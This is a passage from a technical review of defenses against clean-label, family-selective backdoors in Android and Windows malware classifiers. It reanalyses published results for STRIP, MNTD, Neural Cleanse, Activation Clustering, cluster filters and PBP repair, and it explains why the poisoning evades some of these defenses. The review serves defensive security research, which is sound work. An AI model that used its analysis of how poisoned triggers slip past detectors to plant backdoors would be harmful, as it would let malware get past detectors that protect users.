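| Leadbolt only | 0.396 | 2.8% | 10.0% |
| Tencentprotect only | 0.472 | 2.0% | 10.1% |

The baseline's AUC of 0.801 overstates STRIP's usefulness. At a 3% false-alarm rate, STRIP detected the broad backdoor no better than random flagging would. It did well only at a 15% rate, which would make a security product unusable because it would flag about one in seven clean apps.

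STRIP did worse than chance against the selective backdoors at the 15% setting. Its AUC on Leadbolt was 0.396 and varied by only about 0.02 between runs, so random variation is unlikely to explain the result. STRIP needs predictions on mixtures made from triggered apps to be more uniform than predictions on mixtures made from clean ones, but they were somewhat less uniform. Yang and colleagues suggest that adding two sparse vectors tends to produce something unlike any real app, which makes the predictions erratic even when a trigger is present. That would be a problem with Android data in general, and it may also explain why STRIP did worse on the baseline than it does on images.

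The choice of test apps also limits what these numbers mean. The 2,000 triggered apps included both malware and benign apps, and the whole collection has only 48 apps from Mobisec, 142 from Tencentprotect and 210 from Leadbolt. Unless the same apps appeared repeatedly, the protected family made up at most 2% to 11% of the triggered apps, depending on the family. Nearly all the others were apps whose labels the backdoor was not supposed to change. A defender mainly wants to catch the protected malware, and an AUC computed on that malware alone could be very different. Mixing adds features and removes none, so a Mobisec app keeps its family traits in every mixture, and the trigger might still dominate in those mixtures.

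### MNTD

MNTD was the strongest of the four defenses. Its meta-classifier learns to distinguish clean shadow models from backdoored ones by their outputs on a set of queries. Here the defender used 100 queries, each starting as an artificial app with 10 to 100 randomly chosen features. With query tuning, the defender adjusts the queries while training the meta-classifier to make the two groups' outputs differ as much as possible.

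The method assumes that the shadow backdoors change a classifier's answers in a similar way to the real one, but the shadow backdoors are broad. A selective backdoor should change answers mainly for inputs that resemble one family, and few random queries would resemble that family.

Yang and colleagues tested the meta-classifier on 256 clean and 256 backdoored models. With query tuning, its AUC was 0.960 on the broad baseline, and the next table gives its results on selective backdoors under the same tuning. The first column of results is for triggers added only to feature vectors. The other two are for triggers built into working apps. The defender draws the shadow triggers from all 10,000 features in the first of these, and from only the 2,171 features that the attacker could add to an app in the second.

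| Protected family | Vectors only | Built into apps, 10,000 features | Built into apps, 2,171 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 0.518 | 0.524 | 0.515 |
| Leadbolt | 0.545 | 0.514 | 0.476 |
| Tencentprotect | 0.533 | 0.521 | 0.490 |

In a single test of this size, a detector that guessed at random would typically have an AUC within about 0.03 of 0.5, and sometimes as far as 0.05 away, so none of these results is clearly better than guessing. Without query tuning, the selective results changed little, ranging from 0.508 to 0.566, but the baseline fell to 0.836.

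MNTD also detected the broad attack by Severi and colleagues. In the published Jigsaw Puzzle paper by Yang and colleagues, its AUC was 0.919 for boosted trees trained on Windows files from EMBER and 0.862 for a neural network trained on Android apps. The preprint and conference slides appear to disagree because the preprint gives the Windows result and the slides give the Android result, rounded to 0.86. Without query tuning, the average Android AUC fell to 0.459, and the method worked in only one run out of five.

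Both tests of that attack used a poisoning rate of 4%, apparently of the whole training set. On Android, Yang and colleagues first tried 0.1% with a 30-feature trigger, which let through only 33.7% of malware. They then raised the rate to 4% and the trigger to 80 features to reach 89.1%, about the same success rate as their own attack. The attack MNTD had to detect therefore used about 4,000 poisoned apps instead of 100 or 200.

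### An AUC close to zero

In one set of MNTD tests, the target was an SVM, but the attacker, with access to 30% of the training data, designed the trigger on a neural network and then built it into apps. At a poisoning rate of 0.5% of the whole training set, the backdoor let through 84–100% of the protected family. Without query tuning, MNTD's AUC was 0.117 for Mobisec, 0.097 for Leadbolt and 0.002 for Tencentprotect. The backdoor is hard to describe as hidden, because AUCs this far below 0.5 mean that MNTD's scores separated backdoored models from clean ones, but in the wrong direction.

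Yang and colleagues count this as successful evasion, which it is for a defender who trusts the meta-classifier. But an AUC of 0.002 means that the meta-classifier ranked almost every clean model as more suspicious than almost every backdoored one, so the two groups' outputs on the queries must have differed clearly.

Reversing the ranking would not be a practical fix, because the defender doesn't know in advance which kind of backdoor to expect. It would raise the 0.002 to 0.998 but lower the 0.960 on the broad baseline to 0.040. The result still suggests that these models differed from clean ones in a way that a better-prepared detector could use. Part of the difference may be unrelated to the backdoor, for example if the clean and poisoned models had different amounts of training data. Yang and colleagues trained the clean models on a random half of the training set and don't say whether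 they did the same for the poisoned ones.

### Neural Cleanse

With Neural Cleanse, the defender searches for a small trigger for each class that makes the model assign every input to that class, then compares the triggers' sizes. An unusually small one suggests that an attacker has planted a backdoor targeting that class. A family-selective backdoor's real trigger isn't a solution to this search, because it leaves much of the malware from other families detected.

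Neural Cleanse looks for a class whose trigger size is an outlier, which isn't possible with only two classes. After consulting its developers, Yang and colleagues instead compared the trigger sizes found in clean and poisoned models. They let the trigger search add features but not remove them, as in their own attack.

| Protected family | Towards benign: clean model | Towards benign: poisoned model | Towards malicious: clean model | Towards malicious: poisoned model |
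|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 21 features | 28 features | 6 features | 6 features |
| Leadbolt | 21 features | 20 features | 6 features | 7 features |
| Tencentprotect | 21 features | 22 features | 7 features | 8 features |

Triggers for the poisoned models needed about as many features as triggers for the clean ones, and for Mobisec they needed more. Every trigger in the table, including those found in clean models, worked on more than 99% of inputs. Adding about 21 features is therefore enough to make nearly any malware pass a clean classifier.

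This problem would also affect broad backdoors. The real triggers in these tests had 18 to 23 features, so even one that worked on all malware would not have been noticeably smaller than the trigger the search finds in a clean model. Comparing the classes was also misleading, because it takes only 6 to 8 features to make a benign app look malicious. A defender looking for the smaller trigger would therefore suspect an attack on the wrong class.

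The test didn't include a broad backdoor for comparison, so it can't show that selectivity caused Neural Cleanse to fail. Tian and colleagues' results suggest that selectivity wasn't necessary, because Neural Cleanse also missed the trigger of their broad Android backdoor.

### Activation Clustering

Of the four defenses, only Activation Clustering examines the training data, so it is the closest to the filters discussed earlier. It assumes that poisoned and clean samples with the same label form separate groups in the network's last hidden layer.

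Yang and colleagues describe the steps in their preprint. The defender trains the network on the possibly poisoned data and records the 1,024 activations of the last hidden layer for every app in one class. Independent component analysis, a method for finding statistically independent directions in the data, reduces these to 10 numbers per app. The k-means algorithm divides the apps into exactly two clusters, even if they don't form two natural groups. The defender suspects poison if the smaller cluster holds less than 35% of the class, or if the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are, is above roughly 0.10–0.15.

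For each of the three families, Yang and colleagues ran the procedure on one clean and one poisoned model, with a poisoning rate of 0.1%. These are the results for the benign class, the only one that contained poison:

| Protected family | Model | Smaller cluster | Below 35%? | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | Clean | 43% | No | 0.11 |
| Mobisec | Poisoned | 30% | Yes | 0.13 |
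| Leadbolt | Clean | 31% | Yes | 0.13 |
| Leadbolt | Poisoned | 26% | Yes | 0.11 |
| Tencentprotect | Clean | 32% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Tencentprotect | Poisoned | 44% | No | 0.11 |

The size rule flags two of the three poisoned models and two of the three clean ones, so it doesn't tell them apart in this test. The accompanying text lists Mobisec and Leadbolt as the clean models wrongly flagged, but by the numbers in the table they are Leadbolt and Tencentprotect. The silhouette scores don't help either, since all six lie between 0.11 and 0.13.

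The rule also flagged the malicious class in every model, although that class contained no poison. The class's smaller cluster always held about 4% of the malware, and the silhouette scores were 0.34 to 0.36. Malware from 400 families apparently forms uneven clusters even without poisoning.

The poisoned apps were too few for this rule to detect, unless the poison also changed how the network represents thousands of ordinary apps. There were about 100 of them among 90,000 benign training apps. Moving all of them from one cluster to the other would change the cluster sizes by about 0.1 percentage points, while the smaller cluster's share ranged from 31% to 43% across the three clean models.

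A rough calculation shows why k-means doesn't simply put the poison in its own cluster. The algorithm looks for the division that most reduces the average squared distance from apps to their cluster's mean. Separating a poisoned share ε at distance Δ reduces this average by ε(1 − ε)Δ², while cutting a bell curve of clean apps with variance σ² through the middle reduces it by 2σ²/π. For 100 poisoned apps, ε is 0.0011, so separating the poison is the better division only if Δ is more than about 24σ. For a poisoned share of 2%, the threshold is about 6σ. The calculation ignores the earlier step that reduces the activations to 10 numbers and rescales them, so the exact distances would differ.

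The test evaluates a whole class rather than individual apps. Yang and colleagues didn't count how many poisoned apps ended up in each cluster, so poison recall can't be calculated. Other researchers have used the size rule as a filter. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023), a study of image classifiers, removes any cluster smaller than 35% of its class. That policy would remove about 27,000 benign apps from the Mobisec training set and 23,000 from the Leadbolt one. Even if those clusters contained all 100 poisoned apps, fewer than one in 200 of the removed apps would be poisoned. Removing the same number of apps at random would catch 30% of the poisoned apps for Mobisec and 26% for Leadbolt. For Tencentprotect, the defender would remove nothing from the benign class and keep all the poisoned apps. In every case, including the clean models, the defender would also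 lose about 400 malicious apps.

Yang and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the failure: the poisoned apps have correct labels, selectivity makes their activations less distinctive, and clean apps vary a lot within a class. Only the second involves selectivity. Tian and colleagues' broad attack, which also used 100 poisoned Android apps with correct labels, is the closest substitute for the missing baseline, and Activation Clustering did nothing to stop it.

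### Does selectivity make the backdoor hard to find?

*Security through the Eyes of AI* (2025), a survey of malware detection, says the attack evades MNTD because it breaks the assumption that backdoors are broad. Yang and colleagues also put this reason first, though they mention others, including the correct labels, the sparse data and the large number of features an attacker can choose from.

Only the STRIP and MNTD experiments can test the explanation, because only they include a broad backdoor. In the MNTD experiments, at least two things besides selectivity changed, including the poisoning rate. The preprint by Yang and colleagues gives a rate of 0.1–0.2% for the selective models, compared with 4% for the attack by Severi and colleagues. The baseline's rate is not reported.

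The other was the set of features from which the defender drew the shadow triggers. For the baseline, the defender knew that the attacker would use features typical of benign apps and built the shadow triggers from those. In the preprint, Yang and colleagues explain that a meta-classifier prepared this way did poorly on Jigsaw Puzzle, so they chose features at random from the full set instead. The following table compares these tests with those of Tian and colleagues, who used broad backdoors with very little poisoned data. All AUCs are with query tuning.

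| Backdoor | Poisoned share of the whole set | Features available for shadow triggers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad baseline, Android | Not reported | Under 100 | 0.960 |
| Severi and colleagues, broad, Windows | 4% | 35 | 0.919 |
| Severi and colleagues, broad, Android | 4% | 309 | 0.862 |
| Tian and colleagues, broad, Windows | 0.005% | 35 | 0.84 |
| Tian and colleagues, broad, Android | 0.05% | More than 900 | 0.53 |
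| Jigsaw Puzzle, built into apps | About 0.1% | 2,171 | 0.476–0.515 |
| Jigsaw Puzzle, vectors only | 0.1–0.2% | 10,000 | 0.518–0.545 |

MNTD detected the backdoor whenever the defender could narrow the trigger down to about 300 features or fewer, and missed it whenever there were 900 or more. Neither selectivity nor the poisoning rate separates the successes from the failures as clearly. MNTD found Tian and colleagues' Windows backdoor even though it used by far the least poison, and missed their Android backdoor even though it wasn't selective.

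The number of available features could plausibly affect detection by changing how much the defender's shadow triggers overlap with the attacker's trigger. On Android, the shadow triggers had between 5 and 99 features. If the defender chose their size and contents uniformly at random, a shadow trigger drawn from 309 features would share about 13 of them with an 80-feature trigger built by Severi and colleagues' method. One drawn from 10,000 features would share about 0.1 with a 20-feature selective trigger, so nearly all the shadow models would train the meta-classifier on features unrelated to the attack. The pattern could be a coincidence, since there are only seven results from two research groups that used different data and triggers, but this explanation fits the results better than selectivity does.

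The results for individual families also show no link between selectivity and detection. If selectivity hid the backdoor, triggers that let through more malware from other families should be easier to detect. In the vector-only tests, Leadbolt had the least such leakage of the three families (8.7%) and the highest AUC (0.545), while Tencentprotect leaked 50% and had a slightly lower AUC (0.533). Yang and colleagues also report, without giving the AUC, that the Cussul backdoor evades MNTD even though its trigger lets through 66% of other malware. They conclude that the backdoor is still selective enough to hide, but its trigger is fairly broad, so the result could equally be evidence that something else defeats MNTD.

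One result does favor the selectivity explanation. When the attacker knew only 10% of the training data and the target was an SVM, MNTD's AUC was 0.660 for Tencentprotect, compared with 0.457 for Mobisec and 0.551 for Leadbolt. The Tencentprotect backdoor was the leakiest of the three, at 56%. But it also had the largest trigger, with 40 features compared with 14 and 6 for the other two, which could have made it easier to detect.

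Selectivity might also help indirectly, since Yang and colleagues argue that a backdoor for one family needs less poison because it changes the classifier less. That may be true, but several attacks with broad effects have worked with as little. When Yang and colleagues built the Airpush trigger into real apps, it let through 99.2% of other malware at the same 0.1% poisoning rate.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

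That Airpush backdoor would be a good first test of whether selectivity helps backdoors evade MNTD, because it is broad in practice but has the same design and poisoning rate as the selective ones. The triggers for Adwo, Youmi and Kuguo, which leaked 87–92%, could also be used. Yang and colleagues report no MNTD results for any of the four because, they say, MNTD is slow to train and needs separate training for each family. If MNTD scored about 0.5 on these backdoors too, selectivity would be unnecessary for evading it, while a score near 0.9 would be strong evidence that selectivity matters.

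A fuller experiment would build four groups of backdoored classifiers, one for each combination of target (one family or all malware) and poisoning rate (0.1% or 4% of the whole training set). The triggers should have the same number of features and protect the chosen family equally well. The defender would use one meta-classifier for all four groups, with shadow triggers drawn from all 10,000 features, and then repeat the test with a shortlist of about 300 features that includes the real trigger. The effect of each factor would be the change in AUC when only that factor changes.

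With 256 classifiers per group, this would require training 1,024 backdoored models. Yang and colleagues needed five to six minutes to train and evaluate one on a single graphics card, so the backdoored models would take about four days. Training the shadow models would add to that, though the same ones could be used for all four groups.

The group with one protected family and 4% poison may be impossible to build, because more poison made the backdoors leakier in the SVM tests, and a heavily poisoned backdoor might no longer count as selective. The researchers would therefore need to measure leakage in every group. Comparing the two groups with 0.1% poison would still show the effect of selectivity at a low poisoning rate.

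### No recall figures for the outlier filters

Isolation Forest, Spectral Signatures and HDBSCAN are the filters with the most detailed results on malware, but those results come from broad backdoors. Searches of a large preprint archive found no poison recall figure for any of the three against a family-selective backdoor, though a thesis or a less visible paper may contain one. Yang and colleagues mention Spectral Signatures as a possible defense but don't report testing it. Nguyen and colleagues later tested Jigsaw Puzzle against a repair method, not one of these filters.

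The most recent measurements, by Utomo and colleagues, also concern broad backdoors, at a 1% poison rate. HDBSCAN's recall was 64–77% when the trigger combined independently chosen values and 27–44% for two triggers designed to be less conspicuous. As in the older results from Severi and colleagues, recall depended mainly on how unusual the trigger's combination of values was.

When such a filter works directly on the features, there is no obvious reason for selectivity itself to affect detection. The filter's input is benign apps with some added features, not the protected malware, so a broad attack and a selective one would give it the same input if they used the same trigger in the same apps. Selectivity could matter indirectly, because searching for a selective trigger may produce combinations of features that are more unusual or less unusual.

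Yang and colleagues argue that their triggers should not stand out, because each has fewer than 50 features, while the average benign app has 49.5 and some have as many as 182. This shows that the poisoned apps have a plausible number of features, but the combination may still be unusual, because the search does not require the trigger's features to occur together in real apps. If they rarely do, Isolation Forest might find the poison when given a short list of the right features, as it did with the independently chosen Windows triggers.

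On the full set of 10,000 features, all three filters would probably miss the poison because there is so little of it. With 256 apps per tree, only about a quarter of the trees in an Isolation Forest would contain any of the 100 poisoned apps. The guarantee for Spectral Signatures would require a distance of about 74σ. For HDBSCAN, 100 apps are far too few to form their own cluster at the setting that Severi and colleagues used.

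These are predictions from how the methods work, and someone could check them without designing a new attack. The ten triggers built into real apps leak from 4% to 99%, all at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Running the three filters on those ten training sets and reporting recall and clean removal rate for each would show whether poison from more selective backdoors is harder to find.

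## Do defenses designed for malware data do better?

Defenses designed for malware and other security data do better against broad backdoors, but there is little evidence on family-selective or low-rate ones. One filter reduced the success rate of a broad backdoor on Windows files from 99% to 7%. A repair method called PBP reduced the success rate from 83% to 4% for a backdoor protecting a single Android malware family, with 0.5% of the whole training set poisoned. PBP's tests cover only that one family and no lower poisoning rate. The filter's only results below 0.5% come from network traffic, and neither method was tested against an adaptive attacker.

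### Finding the poisoned clusters

*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, a 2024 preprint, shares two authors with the attack paper by Severi and colleagues. Its filter relies on what such attacks have in common. The poison is in samples labeled benign, it repeats the same values, and it uses features that matter to the classifier. The defender needs no trusted clean data and can protect any type of classifier. The filter has four steps:

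1. The defender fits a decision tree to part of the data and keeps only the features that the tree uses most. For Windows files, this leaves 16 of 2,351.
2. The defender groups the benign files by these features with OPTICS, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions, much as HDBSCAN does. Some datasets split into more than 1,000 clusters.
3. The defender assumes that the largest cluster is clean and trains a classifier on it together with all the malware. The next step is to measure the classifier's average loss on each remaining cluster, which is a penalty that grows as its predictions move away from the correct labels. The 5% of clusters with the lowest loss join the clean set, and the defender retrains and repeats.
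4. Once 80% of the clusters have joined, the defender discards the rest. Alternatively, the defender can "patch" them by overwriting their most important features with values drawn from the clean set.

The defender can replace the fixed 80% cut-off with a test of how much each cluster's loss changes once the classifier trains on it. A poisoned cluster's loss should start high and drop sharply, because the classifier quickly learns the trigger. The defender flags clusters whose drop in loss is more than two standard deviations above the average.

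This scoring should work well against poison with independently chosen values and badly against Combined poison. Severi and colleagues' attack tests suggest that the first kind should have a high loss on a clean classifier, while the second should have an ordinary one. Consistent with this, the preprint reports that more of the Combined poison gets past the 80% cut-off.

The Windows tests used LightGBM and a random tenth of EMBER (60,000 files, half of them benign). If the poisoning rates are shares of the whole training set, as in the original attack, they correspond to about 300 to 2,400 files. The table shows attack success rates averaged over two runs. "Independent" combines the results for the rare-value and neutral-value triggers.

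| Trigger | Poisoning rate | No defense | Fixed cut-off | Loss-change rule | False positive rate with loss-change rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5% | 24.5% | 6.2% | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| Independent | 1% | 34.3% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 2.1% |
| Independent | 2% | 59.4% | 21.0% | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| Independent | 4% | 98.7% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| Combined | 0.5% | 3.9% | Not tabulated | 1.4% | 2.1% |
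| Combined | 1% | 9.1% | Not tabulated | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| Combined | 2% | 19.2% | Not tabulated | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Combined | 4% | 49.0% | Not tabulated | 1.5% | 2.4% |

The Combined results are the most interesting because Isolation Forest, Spectral Signatures and HDBSCAN all did about as well as chance or worse against that trigger. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from finding poison, because the preprint gives no table of poison recall for malware. Discarding benign files can also lower attack success by making the classifier label more files as malware, and the false positive rate was highest in the row with the largest improvement for the Combined trigger. A drop from 49% to 1.5% is probably too large for this effect to explain fully, but the preprint reports no control in which files were removed at random.

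The preprint doesn't give the false positive rate of an undefended classifier, so the filter's full effect on false positives is unknown. Patching keeps every file in the training set, and with the fixed cut-off it gave a false positive rate of about 1.6%, compared with 2.0–2.1% for discarding. Discarding therefore produces at least 3,800 more false alarms per million benign files than patching.

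Patching, however, failed as a defense on malware. With the fixed cut-off, it raised attack success from 59% to 68% for the independent triggers at a 2% poisoning rate. With the loss-change rule, it raised success for the Combined trigger from 4% to 20% at a 0.5% poisoning rate and from 9% to 36% at 1%. One possible reason is that a patched file keeps its "benign" label and receives the feature values of ordinary benign software, while the rest of it may still look malicious. Training on many such files would make the classifier associate those values more strongly with benign software, and the Combined trigger consists of such values. Another possibility is a copying error, because the table entries for the two kinds of trigger are almost identical at 0.5% and 1%.

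### Recall on network traffic

The filter's recall figures come from CTU-13, a collection of recorded network traffic in which the classifier must recognize the Neris botnet. The attacker's "full" trigger inserts a fixed set of connections, and the "generated" trigger imitates the patterns of ordinary traffic. The next table shows poison recall with the fixed cut-off, averaged over ten runs.

| Poisoning rate | Boosted trees, full trigger | Neural network, full trigger | Boosted trees, generated trigger |
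|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 89% | 69% |
| 0.5% | 97% | 68% | 50% |
| 1% | 99% | 86% | 51% |
| 2% | 100% | 88% | 62% |
| 5% | 100% | 79% | 35% |

Recall was no worse at 0.1%, or about 140 poisoned samples, than at higher rates. This is encouraging, because there are good reasons to expect the general filters to fail when there is little poison. OPTICS can pick out a small dense group, which the defender then scores separately, so the group's effect on the statistics of the whole class matters less. A similar test on malware would be valuable, because the lowest rate in the Windows experiments was 0.5%.

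The recall expected by chance is unknown because the filter discards a fixed share of clusters, and the clusters differ in size. The defender always keeps the largest cluster, which usually holds at least half of the training set, so removing the same number of samples at random should catch no more than about half of the poison. The filter clearly did better than that against the full trigger, but its results against the generated trigger could be well above chance or no better.

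The loss in performance from filtering depended heavily on the classifier. For boosted trees, the F1 score after filtering was between 86% and 97%, with a false positive rate of at most 0.21%. For the neural network, the F1 score was only 46–65%, and the false positive rate reached 1.6%. The paper's discussion of how well the filter preserves performance gives only the figures for boosted trees.

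Which cut-off rule worked better also depended on the data. The loss-change rule did at least as well as the fixed cut-off on malware, but it did worse on network traffic with boosted trees. There, at poisoning rates of 0.5% and above, the full trigger still succeeded 30–53% of the time under the loss-change rule, compared with at most 6.5% under the fixed cut-off. A defender would have to choose between the rules without knowing which one suits the data.

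The later, published version of *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* omits the malware experiments but adds tests of several general filters on a small neural network trained on the same traffic. Severi and colleagues had earlier run Spectral Signatures directly on file features, so it might have failed because it lacked a learned representation. In the new tests, it used the network's own representations and still did no better than chance. When it removed 1,000 samples, it found an average of 4.8 of the 714 poisoned ones, compared with about five expected by chance. With 7,152 poisoned samples, it found 54, compared with about 50 expected by chance. Activation Clustering flagged groups of 20 to 100 samples and never found the poison at any poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. The paper suggests that small, fully connected networks represent data differently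 from the image networks these methods were developed for.

Neither version includes a family-selective attack. The cluster filter might miss one even if it works well on low-rate poison. Yang and colleagues' search favors triggers that leave benign apps classified as benign. If a clean classifier already labels the poisoned apps benign, their loss will be low, and the defender will add them to the clean set early. The trigger's features may also be missing from the short list that the decision tree selects. Both versions discuss how an attacker might adapt to the filter, but neither tests such an attack.

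### Nested Training and a trigger that works without poison

Disagreement between classifiers is another possible sign of poison. Ho, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems*, used Nested Training to clean the EMBER training data after a clean-label attack. The defender trains an ensemble of classifiers, each on a different subset of the data, and compares their outputs on the training files. Small changes to the features affect predictions on poisoned files more than on ordinary ones, so the classifiers should disagree more about the poisoned files. The defender removes the files with the most disagreement and trains the final classifier on the rest.

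Ho and colleagues report that this raised the poisoned classifier's accuracy on triggered malware from 3.42% to 93.2%. But a classifier trained without any poison detected only 3.57% of the same malware. Poisoning therefore added about 0.15 percentage points to the share of triggered malware missed, and nearly all of the attack's success was ordinary evasion.

Nested Training also raised the clean classifier's accuracy on triggered malware to 93.2%. That classifier had no backdoor to remove, so the gain of almost 90 points must have another cause. The new classifier might rely less on the features in the trigger, which would be a benefit. It might also label far more files malicious, including harmless ones. The false positive rate would help distinguish these explanations, but the abstract reports only the accuracy on triggered malware. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in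 cybersecurity environments*, a preprint, describes Nested Training as resource-intensive and harmful to model performance, but gives no figures.

The result is nearly useless for measuring backdoor detection, although a company mainly wants to stop the malware and may not care whether evasion or a backdoor is responsible. Ho and colleagues state that their method removes "most" of the poisoned samples, but in their abstract they give no recall or poisoning rate and mention neither a family-selective attack nor an adaptive attacker. A better test would use a trigger that works only on a poisoned model. Tian and colleagues' rare-value and neutral-value triggers may be suitable, since they succeeded 0% of the time on their clean network.

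### Adding noise to incoming files

Sensitivity to noise can also help a defender check files after a detector is deployed. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, by Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, considers a defender who already has a poisoned classifier and wants to keep triggered samples out of the next round of training. This is hard because new software also looks unusual, and the classifier needs to learn from it.

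The defender makes several noisy copies of each incoming file at each of several noise levels, averages the classifier's malware score over the copies, and calculates the percentage by which this average differs from the score without noise. Noise should damage the trigger and change the score a lot, whereas scores for new but harmless software should change less. However, any file with a starting score close to zero will also show a large percentage change, even without a trigger.

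STRIP relies on nearly the opposite assumption, that predictions on triggered files are unusually stable. The two assumptions are compatible because STRIP's mixing leaves an Android trigger intact, while noise can destroy part of it. Apps with a selective trigger had somewhat less stable predictions under STRIP's mixing, so a noise test might do better against selective backdoors. But Yudin and colleagues used Severi and colleagues' broad attack in their experiments on network traffic and Android malware, and they call their results preliminary.

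### Repairing the network with PBP

Nguyen and colleagues assume that the defender has received a finished neural network and can't retrain it from the original data. The defender does have a small set of trusted files, both malicious and benign. PBP uses these files to find the weights that seem to carry the backdoor and to train the network away from it:

1. The defender trains a new network from scratch on the trusted files, with two goals. It should classify the files correctly, and the mean and variance of the activations in each layer should match those of the suspect network. Poisoned files influenced the suspect network's activations, so matching them should recreate part of the backdoor.
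2. The defender records which weights have the largest gradients during this training, meaning that small changes to them affect the two goals most. PBP marks the top 5% in each layer and discards the new network.
3. The defender adds random noise to all the weights of the original network.
4. The defender trains the original network on the trusted files. On every second pass through the files, the marked weights move in the opposite direction from usual.

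The update on those alternate passes is

w ← w − η · m · g

where w is a weight, g is the gradient of the loss for that weight, and η is the step size. The factor m is −1 for marked weights and 1 for all others. Ordinary fine-tuning uses m = 1 throughout, and Nguyen and colleagues found that it often leaves the backdoor in place, because clean files give the network no reason to forget the trigger.

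They tested PBP against Jigsaw Puzzle on the same Android data as Yang and colleagues, changing only the apps' feature vectors. The backdoor protected one family, Kuguo. The poisoning rates are shares of the whole training set, and each cell gives the value before and after repair. Trusted data equal to 1% of the training set is just under 1,000 apps.

| Poisoning rate | Attack success, 1% trusted data | Clean accuracy, 1% trusted data | Attack success, 10% trusted data | Clean accuracy, 10% trusted data |
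|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 82.9% → 2.9% | 98.5% → 91.3% | 82.9% → 3.8% | 98.5% → 96.8% |
| 1% | 86.6% → 0.7% | 98.6% → 92.9% | 99.9% → 13.3% | 98.6% → 96.9% |
| 2% | 99.0% → 4.0% | 98.6% → 94.0% | 99.5% → 4.7% | 98.6% → 96.6% |
| 5% | 99.0% → 0.8% | 98.7% → 95.7% | 99.7% → 0.9% | 98.6% → 96.9% |

PBP was repairing a real backdoor. A network trained without poison classified only 0.01% of the triggered Kuguo apps as benign, so evasion by the trigger alone can't explain the success rates before repair.

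The repair lowers accuracy more when trusted data are scarce. About 90% of the apps in this collection are benign, so labeling every app benign would be about 90% accurate. The repaired network in the first row reached 91.3%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to benign apps that the network now flags. If those apps account for the whole loss, the false positive rate rose by about eight percentage points. With ten times as much trusted data, it rose by about two points. Another 20 rounds of ordinary training on the larger trusted set brought accuracy back to 98.2%, with an attack success rate of 5.7%.

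Kuguo is also an unusual choice because it is the largest family in the collection, and its backdoor let through 41% of other malware in Yang and colleagues' tests. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how much other malware their backdoors let through, so it is unclear how selective they were, particularly at the higher poisoning rates. Results might be quite different for a smaller family like Plankton, which has 34 apps.

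The lowest poisoning rate in the PBP tests, 0.5%, is five times the 0.1% that Yang and colleagues used. PBP's results don't get steadily worse as the rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, but the results of other repair methods suggest that low rates can be harder to defend against. Feature Shift Tuning, which pushes the network's final layer away from its original weights, reduced attack success to 2% or less at poisoning rates of 2% and 5%, but left it at 81% at a rate of 0.5% and 99% at a rate of 1%. All of these results are with 10% trusted data.

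PBP's results also depend on which files the defender trusts. In tests at a 5% poisoning rate, PBP cut the attack's success rate to 0.6% when the trusted set included about 30 of the 323 malware families in the training data. With only three families, the attack's success rate after repair was 100%. Nguyen and colleagues allow the defender to reuse training data but do not say what happens if the reused files include poisoned ones. A random 1% of a training set with a 0.5% poisoning rate would contain about five poisoned apps.

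Repair doesn't always work with so little trusted data. The published version of *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* tested Selective Amnesia, which makes a network forget its task by training it on wrong labels, then retrains it on clean data. On botnet traffic, trusted data equal to 1% of the training set did not stop the attack. With 5%, the attack's success rate fell from 65% to 30%.

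### Are family-selective backdoors easier to repair?

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that family-selective backdoors are more fragile than broad ones. They base this on Severi and colleagues' broad attack on EMBER, which still succeeded 15–18% of the time after PBP and was barely affected by the other repair methods.

The comparison has a serious flaw because the broad attack used the Combined trigger, which also evades clean networks. A network trained without poison let through 70% of the triggered Windows malware, so even a repair that completely removed the backdoor would leave a success rate of about 70%, compared with 0.01% for Kuguo. The dataset and features also differed. The other methods left success rates above 99% on Windows, so they didn't get down even to the 70% level, but the comparison still doesn't show that selectivity made the Android backdoor easier to remove.

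PBP reduced the Windows success rate to well below that of a clean network, so it must have made the network more likely to flag files as malware as well as removing the backdoor. Clean accuracy fell from about 99.0% to 96.5%. Half of the EMBER test files are benign, so if the extra errors were all false alarms, the false positive rate rose by about five percentage points, which would be unacceptable in most commercial products.

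### Why PBP has no detection rate

PBP always marks 5% of the weights in each layer, whether or not there is a backdoor, and its only output is a changed network. It has no poison recall because it doesn't classify training files as clean or poisoned, and it doesn't classify networks either. Someone who applied it to a clean network would lose some accuracy and never learn that the repair was unnecessary. Nguyen and colleagues don't report running PBP on clean networks, which would show how large that loss is.

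The missing detection rate also matters in practice, because a company that repairs its detector still doesn't know which files carried the trigger. It therefore can't remove them from its collection or block the account that uploaded them, and retraining on the same files could bring the backdoor back.

PBP also can't be applied directly to LightGBM. It needs layers with activations to compare and weights with gradients to reverse, and boosted trees have neither. The preprint of *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* notes that fine-tuning is not well defined for such models. An owner could add new trees fitted to trusted files, but the old trees would remain and still respond to the trigger. Because the trusted files don't contain the trigger, the new trees wouldn't learn to correct the errors it causes.

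### Scanning one family at a time

Yang and colleagues propose countering selective backdoors by scanning for them one malware family at a time. They say an attacker could get around this by dividing a family into sub-families and protecting only one of them. They tested neither the scan nor the workaround.

The proposal makes sense because averaging over all malware hides a selective backdoor. If the defender ran Neural Cleanse on only Mobisec apps, for example, the attacker's trigger would be a valid solution. However, adding about 21 features gets nearly any malware past a clean classifier, and a single family of similar apps may need even fewer. A small trigger would be suspicious only if it were smaller than the one that works for the same family on a clean classifier, and the defender would need a trustworthy classifier to make that comparison.

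The number of families creates further problems. If a scan wrongly flags 1% of families, scanning a clean classifier for all 400 families in the Android collection would produce four false alarms on average. The chance of at least one would be about 98% if the errors were independent. MNTD would also need a great deal of computation, because it would have to train 2,304 backdoored shadow models for each family, or more than 900,000 in total.

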